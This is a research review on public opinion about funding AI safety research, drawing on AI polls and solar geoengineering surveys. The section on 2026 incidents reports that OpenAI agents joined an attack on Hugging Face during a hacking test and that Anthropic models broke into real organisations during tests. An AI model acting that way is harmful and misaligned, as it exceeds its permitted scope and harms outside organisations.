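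These researchers already knew what machine learning is and weren't deciding whether to pay more tax, so the public may differ from them. If the public did resemble them, a campaign to make AI safety research better known would do little to increase its funding, and a one-sentence description would be enough to get most of the available support. A randomised experiment could test this by varying the description given to members of the public. Surveys on solar geoengineering, which is equally unfamiliar to most people, have examined familiarity with the research itself.

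### What AI researchers think now

The 68% figure dates from three years before ChatGPT, when the field was different. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers more recently, and published its fourth round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent 19,874 invitations in December 2024 and analysed 1,580 responses. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier.

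These estimates measure concern, which is only weak evidence of support for safety research. The sample also probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because AI Impacts drew its names from conferences and a journal where those companies have been publishing less.

The newest poll is much smaller. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points.

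Wanting a slowdown is different from wanting more safety research, although a researcher might want a slowdown to allow time for that research. Most of those polled by Cybernews also thought the greatest dangers came from how people might use AI and from its effects on society. Researchers with that worry might prefer to fund work on preventing misuse, while those who fear losing control of AI would put alignment first.

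## News and messages: experiments on AI, and polls around the 2026 incidents

Few people come across AI safety research outside the news, so news coverage could easily affect whether they support funding it. In the October 2025 Wisconsin survey, people who followed the political and ethical side of new technologies were more supportive of federal funding for AI research than the average respondent.

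Eom and colleagues report 69.9% support among news followers, but they seem to have swapped that figure with the 55.8% they report for AI research in general. They made the same swap for graduates, whose support for federal funding is 68.7% in the summary but 54.5% in the table. The correct comparison is therefore probably 56% of news followers against 47% of everyone.

They also write that attention to news "increased" support, but a single survey can't show this, because people choose their news and someone who already likes AI will probably read more about it. Education is another possible confounder, since graduates tend to follow more news and were more supportive of funding in this survey.

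### News habits and later opinions

Surveying the same people twice can give better evidence of cause and effect than surveying them once. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed a probability sample of 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. The outcome measure averaged three answers, each scored from 0 to 4: support for developing AI, support for public funding of AI research, and opposition to banning AI.

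In the March survey, each step up a four-step scale of how often people followed technology news was associated with 0.11 more points of support, holding education, politics, religion and other characteristics constant. UDaily's *New survey finds science fiction one of many factors impacting views* reports that 67% of frequent science fiction viewers in the same survey wanted more done to develop AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch it. But once Brewer and colleagues added their controls, science fiction viewing had no clear association with the average of the three answers.

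The second round of interviews allowed a stricter test. Among people who had given the same answers in March, each step up in news use was associated with 0.10 points more support in the autumn. This is better evidence that news changes opinion, because an opinion formed in September can't have caused a habit reported in March.

However, part of the 0.10 would have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind. A single set of answers is an imprecise measure of what someone thinks. A technology enthusiast might give a lukewarm answer on a bad day in March and return to normal by September, which the regression would count as a change. Each point of support in March went with only 0.48 points in the autumn. If each step of news use had gone with 0.11 points of support in both months, the regression would still have given

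0.11 − (0.48 × 0.11) ≈ 0.06.

That leaves about 0.04 points per step, or a difference of roughly 0.13 points between people who rarely followed technology news and people who followed it nearly every day. This estimate is rough because the two regressions used slightly different samples and controls.

If the news had an effect, its direction probably depended on what the news was about. Brewer and colleagues found that 55% of AI coverage during the study presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a danger. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each theme when asked what came to mind about AI. Coverage of AI systems hacking companies might have the opposite effect on support for AI from the mostly positive coverage in the study.

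Two other surveys suggest that the link varies from person to person. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 US adults and found that people who saw more about AI in the media were more supportive of AI, particularly if they felt more anger and less hope about it. Yang, Krause and colleagues found that the relationship between people's media diets and their trust in the organisations managing AI differed between liberals and conservatives.

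### One sentence and a picture

The March 2020 survey also contained an experiment, which avoids the problem of people choosing their own news. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave all respondents a definition of AI and randomly varied what accompanied it. One group read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity. A third read both sentences, and the control group read neither.

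Respondents also saw one of three sets of pictures or none. The pictures showed the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking robots, or murderous AIs from films such as *The Terminator*. The outcome was again the average of the answers on developing, funding and banning AI.

| Sentence | Average support, 0 to 4 |
|---|---|
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |

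The only clear difference was one of 0.18 points between the benefits sentence and the dangers sentence. Neither sentence had a clear effect compared with the control group.

Bingaman and colleagues don't report the funding answers separately. The gap of 0.18 points is in an average of three questions, so the gaps on the individual questions add up to 0.54. If the dangers sentence didn't raise support on any of the three, it could have lowered support for funding by anywhere from zero to 0.54 points. Palm and colleagues, whose survey of chatbot users appears in the previous section, give percentages only for the development question. Support for developing AI was 58% in the control group, 59% after the benefits sentence and 55% after the dangers sentence.

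Polls on developing AI can't substitute for polls on funding AI research, because fewer people support the funding. UDaily reports that 63% of people who used voice assistants supported developing AI, but only 46% supported public funding for research on it. Among people who didn't use them, the figures were 51% and 37%. Almost half of Americans used an assistant, so overall support for public funding was about 41%. The University of Delaware's *Media Messages and U.S. Public Opinion about Artificial Intelligence* reports that more people supported public funding than opposed it. As in the Annenberg surveys, the question covered all AI research, not only safety research.

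The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw the voice assistants with the benefits sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the killer AIs with the dangers sentence. Comparing only these extremes exaggerates the effect, because with 16 groups of about 120 people, the highest and lowest averages would typically differ by about 0.3 points by chance alone.

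### A full article

Palm and colleagues suspected that one sentence was too little to change many minds, so they tested whole articles in May 2024. The control group, the 1,330 respondents in their study of chatbot use, read only a definition of AI. Another 829 people read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for health care, work, public safety and education. A further 877 read an article of similar length on the risks in the same areas, including surveillance and students who never learn to write.

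The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for jobs, health care and other areas of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Science overcomes problems rather than creating new ones | No clear effect | −0.22 |
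| Scientists should understand the problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

The article about risks had larger effects than the one about benefits. Palm and colleagues think their articles produced bigger changes than Bingaman's sentences did because the articles were longer and more detailed. But the studies were four years apart, and ChatGPT came out in between, so the public may also have become easier to persuade about AI's risks.

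The comparison with the control group may be biased because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skim. The people left in the two article groups may therefore have been more patient, or more interested in AI, than the control group. Comparing the two article groups with each other avoids most of this problem because both faced the same rule, and it gives a difference of 0.91 points in support for developing AI. That figure also needs some caution, because the published text gives exactly the same effects, 0.24 and −0.67, for this question and for a separate one about whether benefits outweigh risks. This could be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error.

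The last two rows matter most for safety research. After reading about risks, people more strongly wanted scientists to understand AI's problems before releasing more of it, but they were less confident that science solves problems. A news report about AI's dangers could therefore make safety research seem both more necessary and less likely to work. The experiment had no question about funding, so it doesn't show which effect is stronger.

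### When the policy costs money

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, asked about public money, though not for research. They randomly assigned 2,142 US adults to a control group or to one of four messages about AI's effect on the environment. Two messages described how AI could save energy, and two described how much energy it uses. One message in each pair came from a scientist and the other from a journalist. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made almost no difference.

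The researchers then asked about stricter environmental regulation of AI companies and about government subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI. Answers on regulation ran from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged about 42.

| Outcome | Positive messages | Negative messages |
|---|---|---|
| Support for regulating AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

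The effects of the negative messages are less certain than the table suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the effects in advance, so they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in that direction as evidence. By this test, chance alone would produce a rise in support for regulation at least this large 2.7% of the time. The more common two-sided test gives 5.4%, just over the customary 5% limit for statistical significance. The fall in support for subsidies is significant on either test, but only when the analysis adjusts for characteristics such as previous AI use and trust in scientists. That makes the result fragile, because random assignment should make such adjustments largely unnecessary.

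If both effects are real, they suggest opposite predictions for safety research, because funding it costs public money, as the subsidy does, but is meant to prevent harm, as regulation is. Which prediction is right depends on why support for the subsidy fell. If people became reluctant to spend money on anything to do with AI, bad news would also reduce support for funding safety research. More likely, they didn't want the government to pay for spreading a technology they had just read was wasteful. In that case, bad news would increase support for research to limit the technology's harm, provided that the question made this purpose clear.

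The experiment also suggests that a message works better when it is about the policy itself. The positive messages were about energy efficiency in buildings, which the subsidy was meant to improve, and they had the largest effect on either policy. The negative messages were about AI in general. A report about safety researchers finding a dangerous flaw before release might therefore raise support for funding their work more than a general warning about AI would, but none of these experiments tested such a report.

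Reading any of the four messages also lowered people's ratings of their own knowledge of AI and the environment, by 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100 compared with the control group. Readers may have realized how much they didn't know, which is another reason to distrust self-rated knowledge as a measure of familiarity.

### The most compelling reason to act

Campaigners want to know which message to use, which is a separate question from whether any message works. The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI risk, worked with Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations to compare 18 messages in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk, here meaning human extinction or a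 similar catastrophe, did worst.

"Best" measured which messages people found most compelling, to learn what would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one, they saw four of the 18 messages at random and picked the most and the least compelling. A message scored well if people picked it as most compelling more often than least compelling.

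If respondents choose a message about jobs as most compelling 35% of the times they see it and as least compelling 15% of the times, its score is 35 − 15 = 20. A message about extinction with the reverse figures scores −20. Respondents choose one most compelling and one least compelling message in every question, so the scores must average about zero however persuasive the messages are. The scores therefore compare the messages with each other and don't measure how many people each one persuades. The extinction message could still persuade thousands of people to sign a petition despite its negative score.

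The method ranks messages well because respondents can't rate them all highly. But the study had no control group, and it recorded which messages people found compelling rather than what they did. The results support only the claim that people found messages about existential risk less compelling than the others, which is weaker than Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

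The wording of single messages also mattered. Each of the six themes had three messages, and one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health theme's score, which would otherwise have been about zero. Three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe extinction, and better-written ones might have scored higher.

Respondents did not have to say what the petition would ask for. People moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for retraining or a tax on automation, neither of which would fund safety research. Messages about children are more promising, because researchers can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm before a company releases it. Extinction is closest to the purpose of alignment and control research, so messages about it might be the most useful for funding that work, even though they were the least compelling.

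### The 2026 incidents

According to an August report by the research group METR, in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

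A widely reported event like this could change more minds than any experimental message. The best check is a question that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the event. Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026 said AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, roughly the same share as in August 2025.

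The incidents therefore probably didn't cause a large, lasting rise in this particular fear, though a small rise could have gone unnoticed. If each poll had questioned 1,000 voters, the margin of error for the difference between them would be about 4 points. Concern was also high long before the incidents. In May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). That poll used different wording and surveyed a different population, so its result isn't an earlier point on the same trend.

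Other polls from the autumn show high concern but not whether it had grown:

- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in September Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.
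- The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI.

Comparing these results with a poll from before July could easily suggest a dramatic change. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters that ended on 3 June, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

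| Poll | When | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May and June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Reuters | October 2026 | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% |
| The Pulse of NH | October 2026 | High risk of extinction from AI's growth | 33% |

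The 27% cannot be compared with Quinnipiac's 73% or the ABC poll's 33%, because a person can be concerned about something she thinks unlikely, and many more people will say that AI could cause a disaster than that it probably will. The first comparison would suggest that fear almost tripled over the summer, and the second that it rose slightly. The three autumn figures span 40 points, although the interviews were only weeks apart.

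The incidents involved hacking, so they may have had more effect on people's fear of AI hacking. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of job losses (65%) or extinction. Without an earlier result for the same question, we can't tell whether the incidents raised that figure. If they did, control research would have the strongest case for more funding, since it aims to limit what a misbehaving system can do.

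Even a large rise in fear of AI might not produce much pressure for funding. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Governments have to choose between causes, so they may not spend much more on research into a danger that voters acknowledge but rank below other issues.

### Before and after

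The two Reuters/Ipsos polls were 14 months apart, and the incidents were far from the only AI news in that time. Prominent researchers warned of catastrophe, data centres pushed up electricity bills, and AI became an issue in the midterm elections. Other news was reassuring. AI companies signed a voluntary safety agreement, and President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". If the incidents raised the share of worried voters by 5 points and everything else lowered it by 5, the polls would show no change.

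In an experiment, the control group hears the same other news as the treatment group. A before-and-after comparison has no control group, so nobody knows what voters would have said in October 2026 if the agents had stayed inside their test.

Opinion also moves without any single event to explain it. Gallup (2026) has repeatedly asked whether AI does more harm than good. The share who said more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The rise roughly reversed the earlier fall, so the last two figures alone are not good evidence that an event between them changed opinion.

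More frequent polls would help show whether the incidents changed public opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked the same core questions about AI in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. If it repeated them in the autumn, the change between the first two waves would give some idea of the trend before the incidents. If, for example, concern was 50% in the first wave, 52% in the second and 60% in the third, the 8-point rise would be hard to attribute to the earlier trend alone. It could still have other causes, and any second-wave interviews after the news broke in mid-July would make the comparison less clear.

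The flat result in the Reuters/Ipsos polls is consistent with the experiments. People in the experiments read one message and answered within minutes, while voters heard about the incidents amid months of other claims, some of them reassuring. When Bingaman and colleagues showed people both the sentence about AI's benefits and the one about its dangers, support for AI was almost the same as among those who read neither.

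## Solar geoengineering surveys: support for research before use

Pollsters mostly ask about AI as a whole, so their results don't show whether people would support research on a technology they don't want anyone to use. Surveys on solar geoengineering are more helpful, because researchers have asked separately about studying it and using it.

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation management, means cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spread sulphate particles high in the atmosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the planet by about 0.5°C. Spreading particles would be faster and cheaper than cutting emissions, but it would only partly offset the effects of greenhouse gases. It could also change rainfall, slow the recovery of the ozone layer and weaken the political will to cut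 emissions. So far, scientists have mainly studied the idea with computer models.

Few people know about solar geoengineering. Some scientists want an international agreement not to use it, while others want much more research. Funding that research can look like a step towards using the technology, just as AI safety research might look like a way to make more powerful AI acceptable. The sums are similar to those in AI safety. *Public concerns about solar geoengineering research in the United States* (Buck, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2021 the US National Academies recommended spending $100 million to $200 million on research over five years. Public money on that scale didn't follow, but foundations later announced more than $100 million, and Britain announced a $75 million programme.

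### What people knew in 2010

Mercer, Keith and Sharp (2011), in *Public understanding of solar radiation management*, surveyed 3,105 adults in the United States, Canada and Britain in late 2010. To test familiarity, they asked people to define two terms in their own words. A correct definition had to include at least two of three ideas: that someone changes the environment on purpose, that this relates to climate change, and that it is artificial. They removed 212 people who seemed to have looked up the answer online, leaving 2,893.

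Only 8% of respondents correctly defined "geoengineering", but 45% correctly defined "climate engineering". Since only 24% said they had heard of climate engineering, many people must have worked out the meaning from the words. Mercer and colleagues therefore think true familiarity was closer to 8%. The word "geoengineering" did not help people who had to guess, and 43% of the wrong definitions described geotechnical engineering, which deals with soil and rock.

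A definition test would probably also overstate familiarity with AI safety research, because someone who had never heard of the field could easily guess that its goal is to make AI safe.

### From studying to using

Respondents then read a list of four benefits and five risks. Most (59%) thought the information was neutral, but 38% thought it favoured solar geoengineering. After reading it, 72% supported letting scientists study the technology and 14% were opposed.

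Respondents supported research on solar geoengineering more than its use. On a scale from 1 to 4, with a midpoint of 2.5, the average answer was 3.08 for research, 2.49 for use in a climate emergency and 2.23 for immediate use. These averages exclude people who were unsure, whose share rose from 13% for research to 25% for each kind of use.

This result measures approval of solar geoengineering research, not support for funding it. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey on AI, support for federal funding of research was 14 points lower than support for the research itself. A similar drop here would put support for funding at 58%.

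Mercer and colleagues used discriminant analysis to find out what predicted people's views. This method finds the weighted combination of answers that best separates two groups, in this case supporters and detractors. Supporters (29% of the sample) wanted geoengineering used and disagreed that solar radiation management should never be used. Detractors (20%) gave the opposite answers. The loadings in the table run from −1 to 1 and show how closely each answer correlated with the combined score. Answers with positive loadings were associated with being a supporter.

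| Answer | Loading |
|---|---|
| Scientists should study solar geoengineering | 0.70 |
| Humans should not manipulate nature in this way | −0.61 |
| The benefits are important to my opinion | 0.60 |
| Solar geoengineering is natural | 0.50 |
| Trust in organisations | 0.42 |

The combined score classified 86% of people correctly, whereas calling everyone a supporter would have been right about 59% of the time. Political views, education and opinions on global warming contributed little. The analysis left out the half of the sample in neither group, so the score would probably be less accurate for the whole public.

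This analysis uses approval of research to predict support for use, so the loadings don't show what predicts approval of research itself. Detractors averaged only 1.45 on immediate use but 2.37 on research, which is close to the midpoint, so many people who rejected the technology must have accepted research on it.

### Research in the laboratory and in the sky

Mercer and colleagues asked about research without distinguishing computer modelling from releasing particles into the air. Merk, Pönitzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring Public Perception of Solar Radiation Management*, asked about the two separately in a December 2012 survey of 1,040 Germans. Four in five had never heard of the technology, so everyone first watched a video about its risks and benefits.

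The researchers also measured how much people trusted various groups to act in the interest of society and the environment, on a scale from 1 to 4. The last three columns of the table show how much each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer, holding the other kinds of trust, environmental values and demographic characteristics constant. For example, multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise the probability of a more favourable answer from 50% to 71%.

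| Proposal | In favour | Trust in scientists | Trust in firms involved | Trust in government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 80% | 2.5 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Small field experiments | 47% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Use in a climate emergency | 56% | 2.4 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Use as soon as it is feasible | 22% | 1.5 | 2.2 | No clear link |

Trust in scientists predicted support for all four proposals. Trust in firms didn't predict support for laboratory research, perhaps because people expected firms to play little part in it. If the same is true of AI safety research, trust in AI companies should affect support for research at those companies more than support for research at universities.

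These are associations from a single survey, although Merk and colleagues write that trust "affects" acceptance. The regressions also cover only 682 of the 1,040 respondents. Many of the others were probably left out because they answered "don't know", in which case the results are less informative about people with no firm opinion.

More Germans accepted using solar geoengineering in an emergency than accepted small field experiments, so at least 9% would have allowed emergency use but didn't support testing it outdoors first. People may have judged each proposal by its immediate purpose, since an emergency gives a reason to accept the risk, while an experiment carries some risk without cooling the planet.

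Merk and colleagues also found that 71% of respondents thought research would lead to use regardless of public opinion. Since 80% approved of laboratory research, at least 51% must have held both views. No more than 22% wanted the technology used as soon as it was feasible, so at least 29% approved of laboratory research and expected it to lead to use, but didn't support early use.

Agreement bias may have inflated the 71%. Mercer and colleagues' results also suggest that the fear that research will lead to use is a poor predictor of support. Supporters and detractors in their survey were about equally likely to believe that research would lead to use whatever the public thought. People can evidently expect research to be a step towards use and still approve of it.

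Support may depend on whether the question makes research sound like a step towards use. Merk and colleagues cite a 2010 British survey in which only 41% supported *developing* this kind of technology, far fewer than supported studying it in the other two surveys. The surveys differed in other ways, but "developing" suggests that somebody intends to use the result. A question about "developing safe AI" might therefore get less support than one about "studying the dangers of AI", even if the money went to the same researchers.

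Some objections don't depend on what research finds. Thirty-four percent of the Germans would have rejected solar geoengineering even if scientists found that it had minimal side effects. Over 90% of them thought humans should not interfere with nature in this way. People who object in principle to building AI smarter than humans may also keep objecting even if there is evidence that researchers can control it.

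### Worry about side effects

*Fast, cheap, and imperfect?* (Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner, 2018) reports a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 81% supported research on solar geoengineering and 67% supported using it. The researchers also looked at whether people who worried about the technology wanted more research on it or none at all.

Respondents rated how important four features of the technology were to their opinion, from 1 to 4. The table shows the change in support, also on a scale from 1 to 4, with each extra point of importance.

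| Feature | Support for use | Support for research |
|---|---|---|
| It works quickly | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| It costs less than cutting emissions | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| It has unpredictable effects | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| It may reduce society's motivation to cut emissions | −0.04 | 0.10 |

People who gave more importance to unpredictable effects were no less supportive of research. The estimated association of 0.06 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so chance could explain it, but a strong negative association is unlikely. The association with weaker motivation to cut emissions was positive but also uncertain.

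Interest in climate change may confound that positive link. People for whom climate change was an important election issue supported research more, and they also gave more importance to the risk of weaker emission cuts. The regression behind the table doesn't control for this interest.

Rating unpredictable effects as important also isn't quite the same as worrying about them. A supporter who had thought hard about these effects could rate them as very important to her opinion without being worried. The result is therefore moderate evidence that concern about side effects doesn't turn people against research. Such concern might increase support more for AI safety research, which aims to prevent the harm that people worry about.

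### A survey with more opponents than supporters

In September 2024, Buck and colleagues surveyed 3,076 Americans and got a very different result. Only 33% supported further research on solar geoengineering, while 44% opposed it. Buck and colleagues compare this with earlier surveys, including one by Rosenthal and colleagues.

| Survey | Date | Support research | Oppose research |
|---|---|---|---|
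| Mercer and colleagues, three countries | 2010 | 72% | 14% |
| Mahajan and colleagues, US | 2016 | 81% | 19% |
| Rosenthal and colleagues, US respondents | Published 2023 | 50% | 16% |
| Buck and colleagues, US | 2024 | 33% | 44% |

Buck and colleagues warn against concluding that support has collapsed, partly because the surveys introduced the subject differently. They told respondents that the technology could cool the planet but might harm the ozone layer, the environment, agriculture and regional climates. The 2016 survey's introduction mentioned no harms, and the researchers asked people who were unsure for their best guess, which is why its two figures add up to 100%.

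Mentioning risks can't be the whole explanation, because Mercer and colleagues listed five risks and still found 72% support. But they also listed four benefits, and the balance of risks and benefits may matter more than whether risks are mentioned.

Rosenthal and colleagues' introduction was nearly the same as Buck's, but support in their survey was 17 points higher. Buck's sample included 1,076 extra people from five regions, such as Alaska and West Virginia, and the published percentages appear to count them in full. Their inclusion can't plausibly explain the gap, because even if all 1,004 people who supported research had belonged to the main national sample of 2,000, support there would have been only 50%.

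Question order may have had some effect. Before reaching solar geoengineering, Buck's respondents were asked whether climate policies were part of "an elite plan" or a plot called the "Great Reset", which could have made them more suspicious of whatever came next. Support may also have actually declined.

About 20% of respondents thought it somewhat or completely true that the US government secretly uses aircraft to spread harmful chemicals, and another 39% were unsure. People who believed this supported research less than others with similar politics, education and concern for the environment. They may have seen a research programme as a cover for spraying they believed was already happening.

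Buck and colleagues also asked respondents who didn't oppose research to say who should do it, and they could choose more than one answer. Universities were the most popular choice, at 71%, compared with 43% for governments and 33% for private companies. In 2018, Americans also had more confidence in university researchers than in the civilian government or tech companies to develop AI, so the preference for universities could extend to AI safety research.

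### Familiarity and politics

Americans' familiarity with solar geoengineering seems to have changed little. In 2016, nearly 57% of Mahajan's respondents were not at all familiar with it, and in 2024 the idea was new to 57.5% of Buck's respondents.

For *Political ideology and views toward solar geoengineering in the United States*, Magistro, Debnath and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,109 American voters. Conservatives and liberals who were more familiar with solar geoengineering differed less about how well it would work, how risky it was and which climate strategies they preferred. This comparison didn't cover support for research funding.

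Magistro and colleagues suggest that raising awareness could help narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. The survey can't establish this, because conservatives who read about climate technology may have been closer to liberals on the subject to begin with. In Kahan and colleagues' nanotechnology experiment, information moved the opinions of readers with different values further apart.

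The familiarity people report may also include false beliefs. In Buck's survey, people who believed in secret spraying or thought the government was already cooling the planet reported more familiarity with solar geoengineering, after controlling for politics, education and interest in science. A campaign that raised awareness wouldn't necessarily give people the kind of familiarity that Magistro and colleagues measured.

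*Not Yet Partisan* (Koski and Manson, 2026) argues that solar geoengineering has not yet fully become part of entrenched party conflict. But 50% of Democrats in Buck's survey supported research, compared with 19% of Republicans. Both could be right if the gap comes from attitudes to climate change rather than from party leaders' positions on solar geoengineering. The 2016 survey offers some support for this. The association between Republican identification and lower support for research shrank by about 40% after Mahajan and colleagues controlled for gender, age and the importance of climate change to people's vote.

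In the Annenberg surveys, political ideology didn't predict support for funding AI research. This may change if AI becomes linked to an older political dispute, as solar geoengineering is linked to the dispute over climate policy.

### Richer countries are more sceptical

Most of these surveys took place in rich countries. *Drivers and attitudes of public support for technological solutions to climate change* (Brutschin, Baum and colleagues, 2024) analysed surveys of more than 30,000 people in 30 countries, conducted from August to November 2022. The surveys measured support for wider use, not for research. Average support for spreading particles in the atmosphere was 3.05 on a five-point scale in high-income countries and 3.68 in middle-income ones.

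People in richer countries tended to trust industry less, have less faith that science and technology would solve climate change, and expect less personal harm from climate change. Within countries, the same three variables predicted individuals' support. For example, people with the most trust in industry supported spreading particles about 0.8 points more than people with the least. However, the trust question was about trusting industry to use "these technologies" to limit climate change, so it overlaps with the measure of support.

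A general tendency to give favourable answers might explain some of the difference between countries. Middle-income countries were also more supportive of planting forests, but only by 0.15 points. Since support for forests was above 4 in both groups, there was little room for a larger gap.

Scepticism about using solar geoengineering is a poor predictor of support for research on it. Germans in Merk's survey mostly rejected early use but overwhelmingly approved of laboratory research. Similarly, people in a country where AI is distrusted could strongly support AI safety research.

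### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nobody is yet cooling the planet with solar geoengineering, so a cautious person could oppose research to keep things roughly as they are and avoid moving closer to use. Caution is instead a reason to fund AI safety research, because people already use AI at work and at home and would otherwise be using less tested systems. Many people can also judge AI partly from experience, while most survey respondents knew only what researchers had just told them about solar geoengineering.

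Companies build and release AI without asking for public consent, and they wouldn't stop if voters refused to pay for safety research. The fear that research leads to use is therefore a weaker objection to AI safety research than to solar geoengineering research. But government funding is a more obvious choice for solar geoengineering research, because there is no comparable industry that people could expect to pay for it.

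The research also differs in purpose. Solar geoengineering research studies the technology's potential harms and prepares for its possible use, while AI safety research aims to reduce the harm from a technology that companies are developing anyway. People will probably find the aim of AI safety research easier to support, though the distinction isn't perfect because alignment research can make AI more useful as well as safer.

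The German distinction between laboratory and field research may still be useful for AI. Most safety tests resemble laboratory work because researchers try to isolate the system, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. If people come to see safety tests as experiments that can harm outsiders, support could fall, as it did in Germany when the research moved from the laboratory into the atmosphere.

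## Solar geoengineering experiments: what information changes

Rosenthal, Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering*, surveyed 503 adults in Singapore and 505 in the United States in spring 2022. Respondents said how often they got information about climate change from each of 14 sources, such as television, YouTube and friends. They also read a short description of the proposal to spread particles high in the atmosphere, and answered questions about funding and using the technology. People who got more of this climate information were more supportive of both.

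### From climate information to support

Rosenthal and colleagues propose that people who hear a lot about climate change come to believe solar geoengineering would be effective, and therefore support government funding for it.

To estimate the size of this path, the researchers multiplied its two steps. Each standard deviation of exposure to information went with 0.33 standard deviations more belief in the technology's effectiveness. Each standard deviation of that belief went with 0.57 more support for funding, holding the other predictors constant. The path is therefore worth

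0.33 × 0.57 ≈ 0.19,

which is most of the total association of 0.22 between exposure and support for funding. A path through worry about climate change did not work for funding. People with more exposure saw climate change as riskier, but that perception had no clear link to support for funding once the model included their other beliefs.

A single survey would give the same 0.19 if the causes were different. People who are optimistic about technology might both follow climate news and expect geoengineering to work. Some people might also choose high answers on every scale, which would link all three measures even if none affected the others. The model controls for age, education, politics and how much people value the community over the individual, but not for either of these possibilities. Rosenthal and colleagues say their data can't support causal claims.

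Belief in solar geoengineering's effectiveness was still the strongest predictor of support for funding. The second strongest was deference to scientific authority, the view that scientists rather than the public should make decisions about science. If AI safety research is similar, people who expect it to work should be much more willing to fund it.

The survey is less informative about cost. According to the abstract, people who thought the technology was expensive were less supportive of funding it, but the results section doesn't list this among the confirmed hypotheses. The correlation between perceived cost and perceived risk was also high, possibly as high as 0.86, so a regression can hardly separate their effects.

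### Good news and bad news about research

Rosenthal and colleagues measured exposure to information about climate change, not solar geoengineering. In *How Negative Frames Can Undermine Public Support for Studying Solar Geoengineering* (2022), Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, who later ran the experiment with full articles about AI, tested the effect of news about the technology itself. In July 2021, they randomly assigned 1,075 US adults to one of eight versions of a short article, all of which defined solar geoengineering.

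The positive article, headlined "Top American scientists recommend studying solar geoengineering", said the technology could be a fast, effective and fairly cheap way to buy time. The negative article described the scientists' report as "controversial" and said other scientists feared droughts, famines and damage to the ozone layer. Some versions added a paragraph about the benefits of scientific research, or about how politics distorts it.

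Respondents rated, on seven-point scales, how much they supported the United States funding a research programme and whether they thought research would have good or bad consequences. The outcome was the average of the two ratings.

| Article | Average support, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Definition only | 4.42 |
| Positive | 4.57 |
| Positive, plus benefits of science | 4.52 |
| Positive, plus politics in science | 4.35 |
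| Positive and negative together | 3.81 |
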